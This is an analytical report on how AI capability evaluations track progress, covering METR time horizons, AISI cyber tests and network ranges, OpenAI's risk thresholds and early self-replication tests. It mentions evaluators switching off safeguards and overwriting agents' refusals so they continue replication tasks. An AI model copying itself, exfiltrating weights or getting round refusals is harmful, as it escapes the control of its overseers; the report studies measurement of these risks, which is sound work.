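Kwa and colleagues argue that the doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own corrections have had similar or smaller effects. For example, METR (2026) fixed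 a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. The true horizons of recent models would then be longer than METR's estimates, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. Guessed lengths for the longest tasks could also bias the trend's slope, in either direction.

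### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and must be automatically scorable, whereas most real work is messier. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, had a limited resource or required real-time coordination. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

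However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour long, success rose by 40 points in both groups from the start of 2023. This is METR's main answer to the objection, and it is a good one for the range of tasks tested. If messiness only divides the horizon by a constant, models reach each milestone later but their horizon grows at the same rate. A horizon eight times shorter on messy work would put each milestone three doublings later, or about 13 months at the recent pace. But the tasks had messiness ratings only up to 8, so we can't tell from them whether the same holds at 12.

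The comparison with human times has a similar problem, because those times depend on how well people know the code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own software than the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours but might take an insider ten minutes. For an attack on an unfamiliar network, the newcomer is probably the better comparison, since the attacker would also start without inside knowledge.

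More recent evidence suggests that models still lag on work that requires judgment. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

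The time-horizon trend is a better guide to some dangerous capabilities than to others. Success is clear-cut when a model tries to copy itself to a new computer or write a working exploit, so developers can train models on these tasks in the same way as on tasks like METR's. Choosing a research direction or keeping an operation hidden for months depends more on judgment, and the trend is little help in predicting when models will be able to do either.

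### Did the pace change, or did horizons jump once?

Since 2024, time horizons have been above the line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to 2019–2025. Some change in 2024, such as the arrival of reasoning models, might have raised horizons once, after which they went back to doubling every seven months. Or the doubling time might have become shorter. A single jump would bring every later capability forward by the same number of months, while a shorter doubling time would bring later capabilities forward by more and more, and leave less time between an early warning and the capability.

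The rise from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later looks most like a jump. On the revised suite, the horizon grew from about 5 minutes to about an hour, which is 3.5 doublings, while a doubling every seven months would have produced 1.3. Part of this rise may come from the time scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a modest improvement in the models could have raised the horizon across most of that range.

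The horizons of later models are hard to reconcile with a single jump. If horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of November 2025 would have had a horizon of about two and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes, and even the lower end of its interval was 2 hours 50 minutes. By February 2026 the old pace would have given about three hours, but the lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval was 5.3 hours. These models were all beyond the range where Nguyen and Fithian found the scale nearly flat. The comparison treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour estimate as exact, but an error common to all the models would not change it.

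*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found faster progress, using a general capability index. It placed a change of slope in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase the paper was looking for. That speedup is close to the one in METR's data, where the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. However, a method that looks only for changes of slope could mistake a jump for one, so the continued fast growth in 2025 and 2026 is stronger evidence of a faster pace.

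The start of the change is harder to date. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. One year contains too few frontier models to settle the difference. Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

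Anthropic's models may have started improving faster again in late 2025. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

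Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public time horizons show a smaller change so far. Growth 1.4 times as fast would have cut the doubling time from 4.3 months to about 3.1, but the figure reported in November 2026 was 3.6.

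## Cyber-offense scores on short tasks

Hacking draws on many of the same skills as software engineering, but evaluators measure it with separate tests. Most of these are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that comes from security competitions. The contestant must find and exploit a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Each challenge is self-contained and focuses on a skill such as web exploitation, reverse engineering or cryptography. Evaluators score each attempt as a pass or a fail, depending on whether the model retrieves the flag.

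The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need and by the time an expert would take. It measures success rates at four experience levels and uses the expert times to estimate a time horizon, as METR does. Progress across the same models can look steadier on one measure than on the other.

### Success rates at four levels

The best models succeeded on apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report's summary gives a figure of just over 10% for early 2024. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could solve at least one expert-level task. No model could do so before April of that year, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic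 announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

The task counts below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and cover the 70 tasks, out of 96, that AISI uses for comparisons over time. The scores for the three easier levels are approximate figures for Mythos Preview from The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token limit |
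|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 | 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

Mythos Preview probably did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks only because it had 20 times as many tokens on the practitioner tasks. The difficulty labels are also inconsistent, since in 2025 the institute described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience rather than one to three years.

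Progress at the different levels overlapped. The first expert-level successes came in 2025, when the best models still failed at least half the time on apprentice tasks. A model can evidently complete some tasks that demand long experience from a person while failing at easier ones.

A comparison between developers also suggests that scores at the four levels rise together. The institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 with freely downloadable weights, performed about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. If each level depended on a separate breakthrough, models from three developers would be more likely to have different strengths.

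The first expert-level success looks sudden partly because the samples were small. Eight tasks with ten attempts each make 80 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 1% on every task would fail all 80 about 45% of the time. The zeros before April 2025 therefore rule out a high success rate but not a low one, and the true rate may have been rising slowly for some time. The later rise to 73% is far too large to be due to chance, though the higher token limit may account for part of it.

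Progress on the apprentice tasks seems to have sped up before Mythos Preview. If the tasks and scaffold stayed comparable, the success rate rose by about 41 points in the two years to late 2025, then by about 35 more in roughly half a year. The Decoder places Mythos Preview in the same top tier as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the two easier levels, so most of the second rise came with earlier models. An evaluator who tracked only those levels would not have seen anything unusual about Mythos Preview.

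A change can look even more abrupt when the tests are far apart in time. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND reused challenges from an earlier study, in which people using 2025 language models had almost never solved the harder ones. In 2026, Claude models working in Anthropic's coding agent solved every challenge in under an hour. The success rate on the harder challenges therefore rose from near zero to 100%, but there was no test in between to show how quickly. The set-up had also changed along with the models, since an agent had taken the place of a person using an AI assistant.

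### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The institute's time horizons put all the difficulty levels on one scale by measuring the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In its 2025 report, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that it doubled roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time.

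The apprentice scores suggest that the true doubling time was shorter. If success rates fall with task length as they do in METR's data, where the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, going from 9% to 50% on tasks of a fixed length takes about four doublings of the time horizon. The best models did this in about two years, or six months per doubling. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the success curve is as steep for cyber tasks as for software tasks.

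In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated a new doubling time of 4.7 months, using 80% horizons and models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year under the earlier estimate and 5.9-fold under the new one. Some of the difference may come from the choice of period, since the series in the 2025 report starts in early 2023, so the two estimates do not show that progress sped up between November and February.

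The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software tasks over about the same period. The two estimates use different tasks but many of the same models, so their similarity is better evidence that the two skills advance together than that either figure is exact.

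Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with a limit of two million tokens. Both doubling times come from the same group using the same method, so the much shorter one from the later start date supports the view that the pace really changed at some point. A single trend line fitted to the whole period would have hidden that change.

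An earlier independent estimate shows how much the horizons depend on method. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five existing benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, while the institute's figure for the same period was over an hour. Peters later listed single-shot testing as a limitation in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025).

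| Source | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | Early 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

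Peters and Lyptus Research disagree most about the oldest models. If the horizon was six minutes in mid-2025 and had doubled every five months, it would have been about a tenth of a second in mid-2020. Lyptus Research put the much weaker GPT-2 at 30 seconds. Horizons this short are little evidence of hacking ability, and including them can make long-run growth look much faster or slower. The two estimates that start in 2024 are more useful for judging the current pace, and their doubling times differ by only a month.

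### Two models above the trend

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both of the institute's trend lines. The institute said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July 2026 it counted them among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

In its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, however, the institute described the capture-the-flag results as "continued improvement" and used stronger words only for the simulated network attacks. Both descriptions can be right, because a success rate cannot go above 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. On the success curve used above, a rise from 50% to 60% on tasks of a fixed length corresponds to a time horizon 1.6 times as long, while a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to one three times as long. Near the top of the scale, a few more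 successes are therefore enough to make the time horizon appear to leap.

The short tasks also make the leap hard to measure. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. Because the models hardly ever failed on long tasks, the data are not enough to estimate the task length at which their success would begin to decline, so the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges are very high.

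Six tasks are also few enough for luck to matter. A model that reliably solves 70% of all cyber tasks of that length, and never the other 30%, would still have a 12% chance of solving all six tasks picked at random. Its 80% horizon could be below eight hours despite the perfect score. More attempts at the same six tasks would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

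The task times are also uncertain. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If experts overestimated how long those take, that could exaggerate the break from trend, but it could not have produced the near-perfect scores.

As with METR's tasks, the time an expert needs for a task is only a loose guide to how hard it is for a model. With the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview failed about 15% of its attempts at apprentice tasks and none of its attempts at the six longest tasks, though the two results may come from different checkpoints.

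Outside evidence favours a real jump, at least for Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. The gap appeared when Epoch AI added newer and harder benchmarks to a combined index of cyber capability. Saturation also left the size of both models' lead over older models uncertain.

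A jump by the leading developers also affects how long defenders have before similar models are available without safeguards. The institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated the gap at 5.7 months. These figures compare open models with closed ones from before April 2026, and the institute does not treat them as a forecast of when open models will match Mythos Preview. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) warns that progress in frontier models has changed the risks for all organisations.

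### OpenAI's scores and its "High" threshold

The sharpest rise in a developer's own published scores came in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), performance on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI had rebuilt its set of challenges in July, before it tested either model, so the rebuild cannot explain the difference.

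The scoring rule may have made the rise steeper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, based on 16 runs of each challenge. If the 2025 scores followed the same rule and all the challenges were equally hard, success on a single attempt would have risen from about 2.6% to 11%. These figures are not estimates of the real rates, because the challenges surely differ in difficulty, but they show that a change of less than ten points in single-attempt success could produce a 49-point rise under pass@12.

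OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) also describes the model as the company's first trained for compaction, which lets it continue a task beyond the amount of text it can hold at once. That would help on challenges that take many steps, but OpenAI does not say how much of the gain came from it.

This large rise did not change how OpenAI classified its models. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating risk, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach that level, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* reports that its successor did not either. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High.

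OpenAI cannot test for High capability directly, so it sets thresholds on three sets of tests as warning signs: professional capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on web applications, and operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI decided that it could no longer rule out High capability, but did not claim to have shown that the model had it. Fortune (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman put it more strongly, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'".

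GPT-5.3-Codex performed about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on two of the three tests. It matched the earlier model on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, the web application test. OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex separately and judged it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex in its *Model Evaluation*.

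A fixed threshold will produce this kind of result however smoothly the score rises. Suppose successive models score 70%, 74%, 78% and 82%, and the threshold is 80%. Only the last model crosses it, although the last increase was no bigger than the others. If a model must pass three tests, its classification doesn't change until it passes all three, and by then two of the scores may have been high for some time. Models can also improve a great deal below the threshold without changing the classification, as OpenAI's did between August and November 2025.

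When scores are close to a threshold, chance affects when a model appears to cross it. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on operational consistency, the skill that CVE-Bench is meant to measure. If the threshold on that test had been 89%, then over 102 independent runs a model with a true success rate of 87% would have had about a 30% chance of passing, and a model with a true rate of 90% would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing. The weaker model could therefore appear to cross the threshold first.

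A yes-or-no threshold is still useful to a developer, which has to decide whether to switch on extra safeguards for each release. OpenAI had also expected this crossing. It wrote in November 2025 that it expected models to reach High "in the near future", and in December that it was planning as though each new model might. GPT-5.3-Codex came out 11 weeks after the November statement.

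## Simulated network attacks scored from start to finish

Single-skill challenges don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which requires moving through many machines and recovering from its own mistakes. AISI tests this on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that each have a final objective. Testers can record both whether an attempt reaches the objective and how far it gets. These two scores can give very different impressions of how fast models are improving.

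### Steps completed on The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones.

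AISI ran eight models on this range, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), and none finished the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed had already been rising. McFadyen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, levelled off at a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 then got about 11 steps into the attack, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22.

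| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts completed | 95% bounds on the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | 0 of 5 | up to 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 16 or fewer | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
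| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | at least 9.6 | 3 of 10 | 9% to 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | at least 19.2 | 6 of 10 | 30% to 85% |

The "at least" figures count only what completed attempts contribute to the average. Each bound is one-sided, so a true rate beyond it would produce a result this extreme less than 5% of the time. The ranges are wide because a single run changes the completion rate by ten percentage points. For GPT-5.5, dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 completions in 10 attempts, while the AI Security Institute later reported 3 in 10.

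The ability to carry out this attack appeared suddenly in April 2026 if measured by completed attempts, but the average number of steps Anthropic's models completed rose by five or six with each release. Most of the latest rise, from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, came from Mythos Preview's three completed attempts. Those attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6.

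### Luck and accumulated errors

Mythos Preview's three completions against Opus 4.6's none could be luck, since two equally good models would produce that result 11% of the time. Adding GPT-5.4's ten failures to the comparison lowers that chance to 3%. The newer checkpoint's six completions are much stronger evidence of a real difference from Opus 4.6, since equally good models would produce a six-to-none result only about 0.5% of the time. The evidence that the newer checkpoint was better than the first one, or better than GPT-5.5, is much weaker. If the models were equally good, the newer checkpoint would still lead by six to three or more 18% of the time.

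So the improvement was real, but it may have been gradual. The formula for a chain of equal steps converts the average number of steps completed into a success rate per step, and that rate into a completion rate.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied completion rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 11 | 92% | 8% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
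| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Raising the reliability of each step by about three percentage points per model is therefore enough to produce the first completions. None of the observed results is far from the formula's predictions. If Opus 4.6 had a true completion rate of 22%, for example, it would still fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time.

All three models did worse than predicted, though, and the pattern of failures doesn't quite fit steps of equal difficulty. Under the formula, Mythos Preview's failed attempts should have averaged 13 or 14 steps, but they averaged about 18. Some of the later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones, or attempts ran out of tokens before reaching the end. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled more clearly, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then making no further progress. AISI points out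 that you can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan.

The step counts would have given warning of the first completed attack, but only to someone who interpreted them correctly. The first completion came two months after Opus 4.6. A model can finish some attempts while its average is still far below 32 steps, and the equal-step formula already gave Opus 4.6 about a one-in-five chance of finishing each attempt. An evaluator who looked only at the average might have expected the first completion near the end of 2026. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart and their averages differed by five steps, and at that pace the average would have reached 32 around then.

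### Cooling Tower and the steps nobody reached

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it, but the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The earlier failure was weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, as AISI noted at the time. Counting steps would not have solved this problem, because a model gets no credit for skills it would need only after the point where it stops. Testers could check for those skills by starting some attempts beyond that point.

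Three completions in ten attempts are also too few to show how much difference the update made. The true completion rate could be as low as 9%, and a model with that rate would fail ten attempts in a row about 40% of the time.

### Zero Energy

The two older ranges contain a deliberately vulnerable route for the model to find. For its next test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design went through threat modelling and a security review, and it has no intentionally planted route. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

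On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

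Several features of the test limit what these results say about real attacks:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do and not what a member of the public could get them to do.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would.
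- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That leaves an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

The foothold mainly weakens the claim that the models broke into a well-protected network, since they started with access to it. It has less effect on the comparison between models if all three started with the same access. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models still needs an explanation.

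### Sampling error and the size of the change

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, and with 11 in 11 it could be as low as 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. Even on these cautious figures, the success rate rose by more than 50 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were equally good, the chance that GPT-6 Astra would get all 11 successes in their 23 combined attempts would be less than one in a million. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, the chance would be about one in 4,400.

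However, all these figures come from repeated attempts on a single network, Zero Energy, and a model that has found one reliable way through it may use the same route in every run. As evidence about other networks, the 12 successes are therefore closer to one success than to twelve, and they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on at least 78% of similar networks.

The comparison also covers only OpenAI's models, because AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. Another company's model might have solved it earlier or scored in between. According to Thesis9, Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so some of the difference may come from the product line rather than the generation.

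### A chain of steps or a missing skill

If Zero Energy took 32 equally hard steps, the chain formula would give an error rate of 4.6% per step for a completion rate of 22%, and 0.8% for a completion rate of 76%. To move between those two completion rates, the models would have had to reduce their error rate per step more than fivefold, and the factor is about the same for any long chain.

Under Ord's constant failure rate, a 5.5-fold fall in errors corresponds to about two and a half doublings of the time horizon. That would take nearly a year at AISI's pre-April pace of 4.7 months per doubling, or nine months at the 3.6 months reported in November. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, less than five months before AISI published the results. A chain of steps can therefore explain why the change was so abrupt only if the models were also improving faster than those trends, or if GPT-5.6 Sol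 was well behind the best models of its day.

Tests of single skills give some support to the chain explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on short challenges that each test one skill. Average success rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. At 85% per step, a model would complete a chain of 10 steps 20% of the time and a chain of 20 steps 4% of the time. At close to 100%, it would nearly always complete both. The smaller differences on single skills are therefore compatible with the complete reversal on Zero Energy.

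But the short challenges were close to saturated and may have been too easy to measure what changed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder set. Irregular found a sharp increase on that set with GPT-6 Astra.

AISI's account of how the models succeeded suggests a new skill. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. If solving Zero Energy required this kind of research and GPT-5.6 Sol could not do it, the model's success rate there would have stayed at zero however reliable it became at everything else.

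The two explanations imply different patterns of failure, although the completion rate is zero under both. If GPT-5.6 Sol made too many small errors, its attempts should have ended at many different points, some of them close to the goal. If it lacked a necessary skill, nearly all of its attempts should have stopped at the same obstacle. Partial-credit scores would have given clear warning of the change in the first case and perhaps none in the second, so how far GPT-5.6 Sol got is the most useful fact for deciding whether anyone could have predicted it.

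Partial credit is also harder to define on a network like this one, with no planted route, because two successful attacks may have few steps in common. On The Last Ones, the designers laid out the 32 steps and could count how many a model completed. Here, the testers would have to choose milestones that any successful attack must pass, and a model that spent hours on research before making visible progress would get no credit for that work.

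GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 7 of 11 long, multi-step scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, so it could already carry out some extended attacks. Those results would have justified expecting progress on harder networks, but hardly a perfect score from the next model AISI tested.

### Completion for the victim, progress for the evaluator

Complete attacks come closest to the harm a victim would suffer, and OpenAI's risk framework reflects this. One criterion for its top cybersecurity level, "Critical", is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra at that level. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The findings are compatible if Irregular's hardened targets were better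 protected than Zero Energy, but they show that even a yes-or-no result depends on what testers count as hardened.

Completion does not capture all of the harm, however. By step 22 of The Last Ones, an intruder would probably control some of the company's machines and hold stolen passwords, which would be a serious incident even if the database was safe. Completion can also overstate the danger. The Last Ones has no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a model can make any number of conspicuous mistakes and still succeed. Irregular's results suggest that this matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, scored 51% on evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra, which always solved it, scored 52%. The skill that a defended network would test most directly had barely changed between the two models.

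The number of steps completed gives better early warning than the completion rate, at least where the designers can define the steps. Every model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 had a completion rate of zero on The Last Ones, so only the step counts could distinguish a model close to finishing from one far from it. The step counts did not, however, directly predict when a model would first succeed.

On Zero Energy, the completion rate jumped from too low to be informative to too high to be informative, with no tested model in between. The rate cannot show that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra, because both always succeeded, but Thesis9 reports that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168. The widely quoted run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best, not a typical one. Evaluators could also have used cost as a finer measure before the first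 success, by giving a failing model more time and tokens until it succeeded or clearly stopped making progress. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range under such conditions.

AISI plans to split the next version of Zero Energy into two tests, one starting outside the network and one starting from an existing foothold. If a model succeeded only from the foothold, that would show it can do the second half of an attack but can't yet break into the network.

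## Self-replication tests, in parts and as a whole

The result of a self-replication test also depends on where the model starts and how much it has to do. Copying files to a machine that is already running and unlocked is a much smaller task than getting the model's weights out of a guarded data centre and then renting a machine with money the model has earned. Researchers have called both tasks, and several in between, "self-replication", and have reached very different conclusions about models from the same years.

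### Early tests in 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports an early public test by METR. Four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each tried 12 tasks once. The tasks ranged from searching files for a password to setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. Of the 48 attempts, 9 succeeded, all on the four easiest tasks. When an agent refused, a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to the task and let the agent continue, because the test was meant to measure ability, not willingness.

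The researchers chose tasks with different obstacles so that the scores would not all change abruptly when models gained a single ability. But they knew of no evidence that performance on such tests improves continuously with scale. They warned that their results gave little assurance about a next generation of models scaled up a hundredfold, unless someone also tested those models during training.

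Google DeepMind tried to build a more continuous measure. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) sets tasks such as creating an email account, installing a model and setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of ten of these tasks, explains the scoring. Testers can run a whole task or each of its milestones separately. If an agent fails a milestone in all ten attempts, testers can measure how much help it needs. The agent proposes 16 possible actions at each step, ranked by probability, and a human expert picks one that makes progress. Picking the *i*-th action counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, so the agent's top choice counts as 1 bit, its fourth as 4.3 bits and its sixteenth as 8.1 bits.

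This measure can distinguish an agent close to succeeding from one that is far away, even if both have a success rate of zero. But it is hard to convert into a success rate. Every step adds at least 1 bit, so 20 trivial steps add at least 20 bits. As a probability, 20 bits would be about one in a million, although the agent would almost always complete those steps unaided. Milestones have a different weakness, which is that an agent may reach the goal by a route the designers did not foresee.

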